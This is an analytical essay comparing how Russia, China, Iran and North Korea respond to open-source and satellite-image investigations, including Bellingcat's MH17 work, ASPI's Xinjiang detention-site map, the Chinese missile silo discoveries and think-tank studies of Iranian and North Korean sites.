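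In September 2018 Russia's Defence Ministry presented new information at a press conference, and the Joint Investigation Team (JIT) answered that it would study the information once Russia handed over the documents. The JIT's *Reaction JIT to press conference of Russian Ministry of Defense* (2018) adds that some earlier Russian material was factually inaccurate, including radar images said to show a fighter plane near the airliner.

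Lavrov made his remark about special services that October, in an interview with Euronews. He added that the services used Bellingcat to leak information and influence public opinion. By then the group had also published the alleged names of two men accused of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Lavrov's quoted remarks relied on what unnamed Western journalists had supposedly written and did not address any of Bellingcat's findings. More than any other reply, his attacked the source instead of the evidence. It would also matter most if true, because an intelligence front could publish selected leaks without showing where they came from.

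### From words to punishment

On 15 July 2022 Russia's Prosecutor General declared Bellingcat, already on the state's list of "foreign agents", an "undesirable organisation", citing a threat to Russia's security. Interfax's *Prosecutor General's Office brands Bellingcat, Insider, Czech NGO undesirable in Russia* (2022) shows that the order covered Bellingcat's British company and its Dutch foundation, along with The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet registered in Latvia that often worked with Bellingcat.

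The law behind the order dates from 2015. According to OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, the label bans all of an organisation's activity in Russia and forbids Russian citizens and companies from cooperating with it anywhere in the world. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that Russians who merely cited Bellingcat's work would also risk prosecution. Human Rights Watch (2022) says the maximum sentence is six years in prison, and that criminal charges usually require an earlier conviction for the same offence.

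Higgins pointed out that Bellingcat had no staff, money or legal presence in Russia, so the order could do little to the group itself. Bellingcat said the order was meant to discourage Russians from using its investigations and frighten other media out of mentioning them, according to The New Arab's *Russia bans investigative outlet Bellingcat, branding it security threat*, which fits the law's effects well. The order also makes replication harder, because a Russian researcher who wants to recheck the launcher's markings, even to prove Bellingcat wrong, cannot legally work with the group and may be prosecuted for citing it.

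In April 2023 the Russian authorities put Christo Grozev, a Bulgarian journalist known for his Bellingcat investigations, on the foreign agents list, partly for taking part in an "undesirable organisation" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). A Moscow court ordered his arrest on a charge of crossing the Russian border illegally.

### What police and judges found

The Joint Investigation Team (JIT) finished its work in February 2023 with a stronger case against the brigade than Bellingcat could have made. Its investigators matched 15 features of the launcher. They also searched the mailboxes of several people, including brigade officers, which no outside analyst could lawfully have done. There they found transport orders whose route and number plates matched the convoy videos, according to the JIT's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023*.

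Bellingcat's identification of the vehicle has held up much better than any attempt to name its crew. The JIT collected three officers' names but could not confirm that any of them had been involved, and Russia refused to answer questions about the crew because it maintained that no Russian Buk had ever been in eastern Ukraine.

In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence and acquitted a third Russian. The judges found that separatists had brought the launcher from Russia and that it had fired from a field near Pervomaiskyi. They relied on tapped telephone calls, phone mast data, satellite images, missile fragments, a protected witness, and photographs and videos that Bellingcat had also used. The witness had fought on the separatist side, so his account of the launch went against his own interest. The judges did not decide which unit owned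 the launcher. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) attributes the finding about the unit to the JIT alone.

The judges also had to decide how far to trust Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The company argued that the missile had come from another village, Zaroshchenske. In The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges say that the company's ties to the Russian state weakened its evidence, partly because that state had repeatedly presented material that was forged or showed signs of tampering. They add that the company was under sanctions over MH17 and so had a stake in the outcome. But they held that this alone did not make its findings worthless. They rejected the company's calculations because other experts could not follow and check them.

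This is close to the discount that Bayes' rule recommends, and it is a fairer standard than Moscow applied to Bellingcat, which had made its image comparisons public. The Dutch judges also criticised the prosecutors for putting evidence online during the trial in "blatant disregard" of a court decision, and they acquitted the only defendant who had sent lawyers. This gives some reason to doubt that they were bound to find against a Russian company.

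Two international bodies then ruled against Russia in 2025. On 12 May the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The UK Government's *MH17* says that a clear majority of the council's member states voted for the decision. On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the downing and for the additional suffering that its denials and obstruction of the investigations had caused the relatives, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025).

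### Was Bellingcat's identity the real obstacle?

Moscow did not become more receptive when others took over the accusation, which suggests its objection was not to Bellingcat itself. Russia called the Dutch verdict "scandalous" and politically motivated (Wright, BBC, 2023). Two days after the ICAO vote, the Foreign Ministry called the decision illegitimate and complained of a "biased majority", according to TASS's *Russia rejects ICAO Council's accusations on MH17 case as illegitimate* (2025). Russia had walked out of those proceedings in June 2024. It also stayed away from the hearings in Strasbourg, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Moscow would ignore the judgment.

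None of these bodies is a perfect test, because a Russian official could sincerely distrust all of them. Ukraine was a member of the JIT and Russia was not, although Ukraine was a party to the war and, in Moscow's version, the culprit. Dutch prosecutors explain that Ukraine was included because the crime scene was on its territory, and that the other members constantly checked the evidence. But Peskov had a point when he said Russia could not judge results it had no part in producing. The Foreign Ministry also objected that the ICAO council had relied on the JIT's findings, including testimony from anonymous witnesses and material from the SBU. Anyone who rejected the JIT's work could therefore reject much of what followed from it. Russia said it had repeatedly asked the council for a new, independent international investigation, and the council never held one.

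Sincere distrust of Bellingcat does not explain why Russia published altered satellite images, though. If Russia had merely thought Bellingcat biased, it would have had every reason to publish genuine ones. Russia also had a reason to deny the accusation no matter who made it, because conceding it would have meant admitting a role in 298 deaths and in a war it denied fighting.

In August 2023 prosecutors gave the same "undesirable" label to the Conflict Intelligence Team, an open-source group founded by a Russian, Ruslan Leviev, so nationality wasn't decisive either. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that prosecutors called the group's members "pseudo-journalists" and pointed to their links with the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's foundation.

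Bellingcat's identity probably affected how Moscow argued. It gave official investigators radar data and technical files, but answered Higgins with objections that he traced to a blog. In 2018, the Foreign Ministry also used the group's name to quickly dismiss the JIT without discussing the launcher's markings. The ministry would soon have found another way to do this, since the Defence Ministry was already blaming the SBU in the same sentence.

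## How has China answered foreign research on Xinjiang and its missile silos?

On 24 September 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published a map of more than 380 suspected detention sites in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China. Researchers think Chinese authorities have detained about a million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities there since 2017. Ten months later, American analysts found what looked like 110 missile silos under construction near Hami, also in Xinjiang. Both teams relied heavily on commercial satellite images. Chinese officials repeatedly attacked ASPI and sometimes argued with it about individual buildings, but they said almost nothing about the silos.

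### How ASPI found the sites

ASPI's researchers looked for new lights in night-time satellite images, since a new compound and the checkpoints on the road to it show up this way. They then examined these places in much sharper daytime images. They also drew on eyewitness accounts, media reports and official construction tenders, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China running 380 detention centres in Xinjiang* (2020). Tenders, which invite builders to bid for work, are especially useful because Chinese officials wrote them for their own contractors and had no reason to make a building sound more like a prison than it was.

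ASPI identified high-security sites by their walls, watchtowers and barbed wire. Lower-security sites can look like schools or hospitals, so ASPI looked for fences that enclosed individual buildings and for wire "tunnels" that restricted where detainees could walk. VOA's *China Falsely Attacks Aussie Think Tank Documenting Uyghur Persecution* explains that ASPI also treated a lack of cars and people as evidence. ASPI included only sites that the authorities had built or significantly expanded since 2017, and it published their coordinates so that anyone with access to satellite images could check them.

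*Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting* (Robinson and Mann, 2021) counts sites in four tiers of security: 108 low-security re-education centres, 94 stricter ones, and 72 and 107 sites in the two highest tiers.

Some of ASPI's findings suited Beijing. ASPI reported construction at 61 or more sites in the year to July 2020, but also found that at least 70 had lost internal fences or outer walls and that eight of these had possibly closed (iNFOnews carried the figures). The regional government had announced in December 2019 that all its "trainees" had graduated. If ASPI had wanted only to accuse China, it would have had good reason to omit the removed fences.

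### What Chinese officials said

Beijing had already changed its account once by then. Officials at first denied that the facilities existed, according to VOA, but in 2018, as evidence and foreign criticism grew, a senior regional official described them as vocational institutes. Satellite analysis was only part of that evidence, so it is hard to say how much it contributed to the change.

Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin responded to ASPI's map on the day it came out and again the next day. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 25, 2020*, Wang accused ASPI of taking foreign money to support its "concoction of lies against China" and denied that Xinjiang had ever had a detention camp. He mostly attacked ASPI, but he also cited Chinese media reports and "netizens" to say that the sites included an e-commerce park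 and a highly rated housing estate.

The state media outlet CGTN made a more general objection in *The myth behind the allegation of hundreds of 'detention facilities' in Xinjiang* (2020), complaining that ASPI was guessing from signs such as high walls, watchtowers and "fewer cars". The complaint has some merit, because plenty of ordinary compounds in Xinjiang have walls and an empty car park proves very little, but it is much weaker when a site has watchtowers, caged buildings and a construction tender.

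In late November, Xinjiang government spokesman Ilijan Anayt showed photographs and claimed that one "detention center" in Turpan was a local administrative building and that others in Kashgar were care homes, logistics parks and high school buildings, according to Cui and Mao (2020) in *Use of Xinjiang satellite images 'misleading'*. Ilijan also called ASPI an anti-China tool of the US government and said nobody needed satellites to learn about Xinjiang because the region was open. Lew, in *Australian researcher hits back at Chinese tabloid over Xinjiang report*, reports that ASPI analyst Nathan Ruser called a Chinese newspaper's version of these rebuttals, which covered four sites, "straight-up lies".

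On 21 January 2021, two days after the US government accused China of genocide in Xinjiang, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, blamed the accusation on "fabrications" by ASPI and Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the camps. According to The New Daily (2021), ASPI replied that the ministry had "at no stage" addressed the detail of its work. That was nearly right, because Wang had disputed only two of the 380 sites in September, relying on unnamed internet users, and the spokesman with the photographs worked for the regional government, not the ministry.

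At a foreign ministry press conference in Beijing on 9 April, Xinjiang government spokesman Xu Guixiang disputed ASPI's list of 380 suspected detention sites. He said that 343 of them, or 90%, were ordinary schools, government offices, hospitals, homes or shops.

### Testing the 343 claim

This was a substantive and testable rebuttal, but Mai points out in *Xinjiang ‘internment camps’* that Xu did not say what the other 37 buildings were. Press accounts of the briefing give only a total and a few kinds of building. A list matching each of ASPI's coordinates to a named school or clinic would have been far more persuasive, and the authorities must have had one if they had really checked all 380.

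Xu's total is hard to reconcile with ASPI's tiers. Even if every site in the lowest tier were an ordinary school or hospital, the total would still include about 235 sites from the stricter tiers. The top two tiers contain 179 compounds with secure housing or fortified cell blocks. Since Xu's count leaves only 37 sites unexplained, roughly 140 of those compounds would have to be schools, offices, hospitals, homes or shops. Xu could reach the total by counting police detention centres as government offices, but it would then no longer contradict ASPI.

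A school can also be a former camp, so a photograph of its pupils in 2021 can't show who was living there in 2018. ASPI had itself described a school in the city of Kashgar that became a large re-education centre in 2017 and may since have closed. Robinson and Mann show another apparent conversion in Ili prefecture, where a large new building went up inside a school compound in 2018.

Robinson and Mann, who work at the American research organisation RAND, also measured the monthly night-time light at all 380 sites from 2014 to 2020. At 69% of them, a long period of growth began between 2016 and early 2019. These periods lasted 27 months on average and ended with the sites giving off 370% more light. That fits a coordinated building campaign, but new schools would also increase the light. Chinese officials would not regard the study as neutral replication, because it started from ASPI's list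 and was published on Tearline, a website of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government.

RAND's researchers thought ASPI had misread its top two tiers, and that the supposed maximum-security prisons were really centres for short-term and pre-trial detention. Tearline's *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?* adds that from early 2019 to mid-2020 night-time light was declining at about 100 sites in an average month, which "at face value" fits Beijing's claim to have wound the system down. The decline could also mean that builders had finished and switched off their floodlights. RAND eventually concluded that the overwhelming majority of the sites were still active, according to *What Can Nighttime Lighting Tell Us About China's Uyghur Detention Facilities?*, a summary on the US intelligence agencies' public website.

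In August 2020, a month before ASPI published, BuzzFeed News (2020) had mapped 268 fortified compounds in the region. Other sources, such as procurement documents and academic research, also indicated that 92 of these were detention centres, and journalists had visited 19 of the 92. The only evidence for the other 176 was satellite images.

Guan Heng, a Chinese citizen from Henan province, then checked some of BuzzFeed's coordinates in person, which no foreign think tank could easily do. In October 2020 he rented a video camera with a long lens and drove through Xinjiang for three days. *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom* (Lu, 2025) describes mixed results. One site that BuzzFeed had marked as low suspicion was a pink house with no barbed wire, and a drug rehabilitation centre on a busy street in Hami also seemed to him an unlikely camp. But several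 markers led to walled detention centres, and outside Urumqi he filmed a huge compound that no map showed, with red lettering on its roofs about reform through labour. Guan also noticed that any ordinary jail has watchtowers and wire, so nobody can tell from the outside, or from satellite images, whether a building's inmates are Uyghurs held without trial.

Guan Heng's video is the closest thing to a replication from China. It covers only a few sites, most of them from BuzzFeed's list and not ASPI's, and BuzzFeed had not put either the pink house or the rehabilitation centre in its highest category of suspicion. Guan did not dare publish the video until he had left China. Afterwards, he and his mother say, state security officers interrogated his father and summoned other relatives. An American immigration judge later granted him asylum, finding that he had a "well-founded fear" of persecution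 in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese national Guan Heng who filmed Xinjiang facilities granted US asylum*. Guan's experience is hard to reconcile with Ilijan's remark that Xinjiang is open and needs no satellites.

ASPI has admitted some mistakes. By April 2021 it had added 11 sites and removed six, bringing the total to 385. Four of the six were duplicates, and ASPI no longer believed the other two were operating as detention centres. More errors probably remain in the lowest tier, where camps and schools look most alike. But nothing Xu produced comes close to supporting an error rate of 90%.

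At the same briefing, Xu said that ASPI's project and two other foreign databases held details of 12,050 people from Xinjiang. He said 1,342 of them had never existed, 6,962 were living normally, 3,244 were in prison, and the rest had died or lived outside mainland China. He was attacking the databases, but by his own count nearly nine in ten of the people listed were real and more than a quarter were in prison.

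### Sanctions on researchers

On 22 March 2021, the European Union imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on ten people and four organisations. Eight of the people were politicians, and the other two were Zenz and a Swedish scholar, Björn Jerdén. The organisations included the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) accused them all of spreading "lies and disinformation" but did not specify any. The sanctions bar the ten people and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restrict the ten and their associated companies and institutions from doing business with China.

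The order also had effects outside China. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* reports a warning that a conference in Europe had already withdrawn an invitation to one of the sanctioned researchers. MERICS is affiliated with two German universities and funded by a private German foundation. The China Project's *Editor’s note for Friday, March 26, 2021* (2021) observed that, unlike Zenz, MERICS was not known for research on Uyghurs. But it was the largest think tank in Europe devoted to China, which made it an obvious target for a government that wanted to punish a European institution.

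On 26 December 2023 the ministry announced sanctions that went further than the order of 22 March. They targeted Kharon, a data firm in Los Angeles; its director of investigations, Edmund Xu; and Nicole Morgret, an analyst affiliated with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group. Morgret had written in 2022 about coerced labour in Xinjiang's factories. China barred Xu and Morgret from entering the country, froze any assets that they or Kharon held there, and prohibited Chinese organisations and individuals from dealing or cooperating with them (Fortune's *‘China will not flinch’* (2023)). The ban on cooperation hinders replication, as Russia's ban on Bellingcat does.

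The ministry cited the US government's annual report on human rights in Xinjiang as its reason, not any particular error by Kharon. The Associated Press could not establish whether the two analysts had any connection with the US government.

### The silos

On 30 June 2021 the Washington Post reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California had found 119 silo construction sites near Yumen, a city in Gansu province. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a second silo field, near Hami, on 26 July. In August a third group found at least 29 more sites in Inner Mongolia, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). That group was the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, though its analyst used European Space Agency images.

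Analysts identified the suspected silos at Yumen and Hami mainly from inflatable domes, which stood in a grid with about two miles between sites. China had put up similar domes at Jilantai, a missile training area where earlier images had shown silo hatches. The evidence grew stronger when workers began removing the domes. By late 2021 they had uncovered at least 29 of the Yumen sites, and images showed what looked like a hatch on a raised mound, with an access road wide enough for a missile transporter to turn. In *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021), FAS still called the silos "suspected" and warned readers about confirmation bias.

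When the Associated Press asked about Hami, China's Foreign Ministry said on 30 July that it was not aware of the situation. According to FAS, more than three months after the Hami announcement the government had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos.

Hu Xijin, then editor of the nationalist Chinese tabloid Global Times, suggested on WeChat that Jeffrey Lewis, who had described the Middlebury findings to the Washington Post, had "blurted the nonsense out" without knowing the basics of the DF-41 missile. Hu seems to have meant that the DF-41 travels on a truck, but ABS-CBN's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?* explains that it can also go in a silo. Hu's post was not a government statement.

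The Global Times editorial *US triggers China’s urgency to strengthen nuclear deterrent* (2021), published the day after the Hami announcement, attributes the theory that the silos were really a wind farm to "some people in China" and adds that official sources had not confirmed it. Foreigners sometimes treat the theory as Beijing's official explanation.

The theory that the structures were for wind turbines was not absurd. FAS examined a site elsewhere in China with similar spacing, and sharper images showed much smaller structures that were for wind turbines. It also saw some evidence of turbines among the silos at Yumen. Futurism's *What's the carbon footprint of mutually assured destruction?* (2021) recounts that an American imagery analyst, James Lewis, later reported a large new wind farm that appeared to be connected to the silos. So there probably were turbines in the area, but they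 do not explain the hatches, and some American missile silos also have wind turbines nearby.

### Ties or subject?

Beijing's replies evidently depended much more on the subject of the research than on who had done it. The US Air Force's own institute drew no harsher a reply than FAS, which credits four private foundations with funding its silo research. Bugos and Masterson, writing in September 2021, found no official response to any of the three silo discoveries beyond the ministry's remark about Hami. Yet Beijing sanctioned MERICS, which is also privately funded, over a subject it was not known for.

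China's different responses to the two kinds of research make sense given what it stands to gain. Silos deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them, and The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) argued that the Hami silos were "clearly being built to be discovered". Beijing's silence let foreigners publicize the silos while leaving them unsure how many would hold missiles. The Global Times editorial came close to welcoming the attention, saying that China could easily expand its arsenal if it wanted to. China would gain no similar benefit from confirming that a compound holds Uyghurs without trial.

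Analysts' ties did affect what Chinese officials said once they had decided to attack. ASPI takes money from the Australian and American governments, and nearly every Chinese reply to it mentions its backers. Officials also liked to quote the institute's Australian critics. In November 2021, for example, Ilijan cited a former Australian ambassador who had called ASPI "the architect of the China threat theory in Australia" (Zhang (2021), in *Xinjiang governance report full of bias, smearing*). The tactic is sensible because criticism from an analyst's own country is harder to dismiss as hostile. The only factual objection quoted from Ilijan that day was that a supposed satellite photo was really an interactive map. He had made the same objection a year earlier about a different ASPI report.

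Chinese officials treated ASPI the most harshly, but they also engaged the most with its research. They named buildings, showed photographs and gave a figure in reply, which puts them on the lowest level of acceptance. The ministry did not insult the silo analysts, but it did not respond to the substance of their work either.

Another explanation, which these two cases can't rule out, is that Beijing cares less about the subject of a finding than about what foreign governments do with it. Research on Xinjiang led Western governments to act against China, and Beijing's attacks often followed those actions. Hua spoke two days after the American genocide accusation, and the sanctions of 22 March 2021 and December 2023 were both retaliation. In June 2022, on the day an American law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour took effect, the state news agency Xinhua released a video accusing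 Zenz of fabricating the law's basis, according to the Jamestown Foundation, which publishes Zenz's work. The silo discoveries alarmed American generals and members of Congress but led to no comparable penalty. China later blacklisted TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes computer chips apart, which at least suggests that human rights researchers are not the only ones at risk.

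## How have Iran and North Korea answered satellite-image analysis?

Iran's foreign minister has answered satellite pictures of hidden sites quickly and scornfully, while North Korean officials usually don't answer them at all. Such pictures contradict Iran's claim that its nuclear programme is peaceful, but they often fit North Korea's boasts about its nuclear weapons.

### Two claims in the spring of 2025

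On 9 May 2025, sixteen days after his post about "scary-looking satellite images", Araghchi wrote that "more Very Scary Satellite Images" were circulating. The two sets of images had little in common. The April report came from the Institute for Science and International Security, and the May claim came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), a coalition of exiled opponents of the government.

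In the April report, Albright and Burkhard are mostly careful about what pictures can show. They could see the new wall around the mountain near Natanz but not the inside of the tunnels, so they reasoned from other facts. The new halls were deeper than those at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, and seemed to have space to spare. Over the previous year Iran had also installed about 6,000 advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, all made without IAEA monitoring. Iran could therefore probably hide a few thousand more in the mountain. Albright and Burkhard did not say that it had, and wrote that no evidence of a centrifuge plant in the older tunnels had emerged. Their weakest evidence was that "at least one Western government" feared part of the new complex was already operating. Readers can't check this claim, and it suggests to Iranian officials that the institute hears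 from Western governments.

Araghchi's claim that the IAEA monitored all of Iran's enriched uranium did not answer this argument, which was largely about unmonitored centrifuges. But another part of his post came close to explaining the wall. According to Iran International, he said Iran's security services were on high alert because of past sabotage and assassination attempts. Albright and Burkhard had similarly concluded that Iran feared someone might enter the tunnels undetected. So the two sides apparently agreed on why Iran would want a wall, and Araghchi could have said so without revealing much.

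The May claim was more dramatic but had less evidence to support it. In Fox News' *Satellite images reveal alleged secret Iranian nuclear weapons facility*, the NCRI described a compound of nearly 2,500 acres in Semnan province, disguised as a chemical company. It said Iranian officials called the compound the "Rainbow Site" and that Iran used it to extract tritium, a form of hydrogen that can make nuclear weapons more powerful. Satellite pictures can show a compound, but the tritium claim depended on the NCRI's word.

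Iran's mission to the United Nations called the story "fabricated" and said that the NCRI gives fake reports to Western intelligence services, then turns to the media when the services find them baseless, according to Iran International's *Iran rejects Fox News report on alleged nuclear site as 'fabricated'* (2025). Araghchi called the group "Saddam's Iranian henchmen" (its main member group fought on Iraq's side in the Iran-Iraq war) and accused Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, of using "sock puppets", according to Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated* (2025). As reported, neither the mission nor Araghchi said what the compound was.

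This attack on the source had more merit than the one in April, because the NCRI's record is mixed. In 2002 it revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, which was real. It also made the 2015 claim about a Tehran basement that Jeffrey Lewis's team disproved, so it makes sense to wait for other evidence before believing a new claim from the group.

Some of Iran's harshest American critics questioned the NCRI's claims. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, said that experts such as Albright were "not seeing signatures of a tritium-related facility" and that tritium also has civilian uses. Lappin quotes her in *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks* urging caution about the claims, though she also thought Iran was probably experimenting with work relevant to nuclear weapons. Her doubts went against her own side's interest,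 so quoting them would have served Iran better than calling the NCRI a cult.

Araghchi's complaint about timing is harder to assess. The April report came out days before a round of technical talks, and the Fox story appeared three days before the fourth round of US-Iran negotiations. But the two governments met so often that spring that almost anything published about Iran would have come shortly before a meeting. Analysts also have an innocent reason to publish just before talks, when negotiators can use the information.

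### Sanctions on a think tank

Quoting Stricker would have been awkward for Araghchi, because her employer, FDD, was on Iran's own sanctions list. Iran's Foreign Ministry added FDD and its chief executive, Mark Dubowitz, on 24 August 2019. In *Foreign Ministry Blacklists ‘Foundation for Defence of Democracies’* (2019), the ministry accused them of helping to design and intensify "economic terrorism", its term for US sanctions. It also accused them of "fabricating and spreading lies" but did not identify any lies.

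The main charge against FDD was worded in hostile terms but had a factual basis, since FDD did lobby for tougher sanctions. The charge did not concern satellite images. The case therefore differs from Russia's ban on Bellingcat and China's sanctions on Kharon, which punished organisations known mainly for research.

Iran Times (2019) reported that the ministry did not explain what the measure would do, although an Iranian news agency said it applied to any cooperation by Iranian citizens with FDD or Dubowitz. The ministry also left room for Iran's courts and security agencies to act against FDD's "Iranian and non-Iranian collaborators". FDD called the sanctions "a badge of honor", Jewish Journal reported, but Iranian researchers had more to fear from them.

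### Publishing after the bombing

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, but not the mountain tunnels that Albright and Burkhard had described in April. This is weak evidence against the idea that their institute was picking targets, since the tunnels were unfinished and very deep, which could also explain why they were spared.

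Satellite images became more important after the bombing stopped, because Iran let IAEA inspectors return only to undamaged sites and outsiders had to rely heavily on satellites to monitor the others. According to Iran International's *No sign of Iranian efforts to access enriched uranium stocks at Isfahan* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security reported in July that Iran had not begun digging out the tunnels where analysts believed it kept much of its enriched uranium. Tehran considers the institute hostile, so a finding in Iran's favour should have been fairly convincing. The institute was less reassuring about the mountain near Natanz. It noted that a truck had left the tunnel area on 18 June and asked whether Iran had moved uranium or equipment inside before the American strikes, though one truck is not enough evidence to tell.

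In December the institute reported that Iran had put panels over the ruins of a smaller enrichment plant at Natanz. It concluded that Iran wanted to search the rubble "out of sight of prying eyes", according to Iran International's *Satellite images show activity at damaged Iranian nuclear site* (2025). The institute had also seen a large black cover over what it thought was a chamber for testing explosives at Taleghan 2, a site linked to Iran's former weapons programme. If the institute was right about both, Iran was responding to satellite surveillance, though probably more to foreign spy satellites than to think tanks.

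By February 2026 the analysts were describing Iran's preparations to withstand another attack. On 9 February the institute reported that Iran had buried every entrance to one tunnel complex. It said the soil would help "dampen any potential airstrike" and hinder a special forces raid to seize uranium, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*. The United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign later that month. An Iranian officer could reasonably have read the institute's remarks as guidance for an attacker, though most readers would have taken them as an explanation of why Iran was moving so much earth.

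There is no public evidence that either air force relied on the institute, and both had better sources. But the strikes made false reports more dangerous. In April 2025, a false report about a tunnel might have spoiled a negotiation or led to more sanctions, while a year later, one about a site like the Semnan compound might have helped to get it bombed.

The strikes also gave Iran a better reason not to address what the images showed, since explaining what is in a tunnel would help an enemy decide whether to bomb it. Araghchi's claim that the pictures served Israel's plans probably sounded more believable to Iranians after Israel had bombed the country, even though the bombing did nothing to prove it.

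### North Korea and the Sakkanmol base

North Korea rarely answers Western institutes by name. It has made no well-known reply to 38 North, a Washington-based website that regularly publishes satellite analysis of its sites. But Pyongyang clearly follows what foreigners say about it. In 2017 its state news agency, KCNA, dismissed a Japanese broadcaster's report that a collapse at the nuclear test site may have killed more than 200 people (Ynet's *North Korea dismisses report that sixth nuclear test killed many people* (2017)). In March 2022, when Seoul and Washington said that recent satellite tests were really missile tests, a North Korean outlet accused South Korea of a double standard, according to The Korea Times' *NK outlet slams South Korea for denouncing satellite project as ICBM development* (2022).

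The main exception concerns the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. On 12 November 2018, five months after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore, CSIS said it had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared North Korean missile bases. *Undeclared North Korea* introduced a series on the bases, and the first detailed study covered Sakkanmol, 135 kilometres north-west of Seoul.

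A satellite image from March 2018 showed seven tunnel entrances at Sakkanmol, each wide enough for a missile launcher and protected by a bank of earth about 20 metres high. CSIS concluded that the base housed short-range missiles and could easily take medium-range ones. Joseph Bermudez, who co-wrote the study, had been studying North Korea's missile forces since 1985, partly by interviewing defectors and intelligence officials. The study was not purely open-source analysis, because nobody else can check those interviews, although anyone can buy the image.

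The New York Times reported the findings as evidence of a "great deception", and the South Korean presidency objected the next day. President Moon Jae-in's government had worked hard for the talks between Trump and Kim. Its spokesman, Kim Eui-kyeom, said there was "nothing new" in the report, because South Korean and American intelligence agencies had been watching the bases in more detail with military satellites. He also said that Sakkanmol had nothing to do with long-range missiles and that North Korea had never promised to dismantle it (Lee (2018), in *Secret missile sites?*). An official told CNN (2018) that words like "undeclared" and "deception" could "block the talks". South Korea, an American ally, was making much the same complaint that Araghchi made in 2025.

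Trump, who had been praising his own diplomacy, also tweeted that there was "nothing new" about the sites and called the Times story inaccurate (The Hill's *Trump*).

Much of this criticism was fair when applied to the newspaper's framing. The Times said that North Korea was continuing to make improvements at more than a dozen bases. But a South Korean lawmaker pointed out that the published picture of Sakkanmol was taken before the Singapore summit, and CSIS had seen only minor changes there in recent years. Some American specialists agreed with Seoul. In 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018), the analyst Leon Sigal accused the paper of "tendentious hyperbole". When CSIS published another study in the series two months later, 38 North's *Reports of “Secret” North Korean Missile Bases* (2019) complained that the base in question dated from at least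 the 1960s and that the Singapore statement did not mention missiles. But the same article acknowledges that UN Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea to have such bases, whatever Kim promised Trump.

The South Korean presidency belittled the report and dismissed its source as merely civilian, but its reply also confirmed the central finding, that the base existed. Its spokesman said that Sakkanmol was a base for "short-range missiles like the 'Scud' or 'Nodong'", and CSIS added his statement to its study as supporting evidence. The statement arguably also supported CSIS's more worrying suggestion, since analysts usually class the Nodong as a medium-range missile. Pyongyang is not known ever to have mentioned the base.

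North Korea had not commented on the CSIS report by 14 November, according to The Korea Times (2018). Then, over a weekend, several of its media outlets called the report insulting and "full of lies and errors", NK News reported. By then, South Korea and the United States, which both had strong reasons to protect the talks, had said they knew about the bases.

CSIS now expects North Korea to respond more through actions than statements. In *Yongdok-tong Nuclear High Explosive Test Facility*, CSIS warns that publishing its findings might lead North Korea to stop explosive tests at the site or move them elsewhere, which would make them harder to find. CSIS is predicting this response and has not seen it happen there.

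### Kim Yo Jong and the two photographs

North Korea's most detailed answer to outside experts was about pictures it had published itself. On 19 December 2022 state media released two black-and-white photographs of Seoul and Incheon, apparently from a test satellite launched the day before. State media called the launch the final stage before putting up a spy satellite by April 2023, according to DW's *North Korea conducts test launch for planned spy satellite* (2022). Experts in Seoul said the pictures were too poor for spying, and some suspected the launch was cover for a missile test.

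Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, replied the next day. She compared the criticism to "dog barking" but also addressed its substance. According to Udayavani, an Indian newspaper, she said the satellite had carried a commercial camera because an expensive one would be wasted on a single test. She said that North Korea had used two outdated missiles as launch vehicles, one to test tracking and signals and the other to take pictures. Her explanation of the camera is plausible, but in giving it she accepted that the pictures were poor, and it doesn't show that North Korea could take better ones.

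Kim also responded to an older doubt about whether North Korea's intercontinental missiles could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. She asked how North Korea could have received data from its warheads until they landed if they had burned up on the way, but she did not release the data. Even the data would not have settled the question, because North Korea had fired these missiles almost straight up, and a warhead aimed at the United States would come down at a shallower angle and spend longer in the atmosphere. She offered to settle the matter by firing one at a normal angle: "We can try it soon and once you see it, you'll know" (Seo and Lendon, in *North Korea ready to prove ICBM progress by firing at normal trajectory*). The intercontinental missiles that North Korea tested in 2023 still flew steeply.

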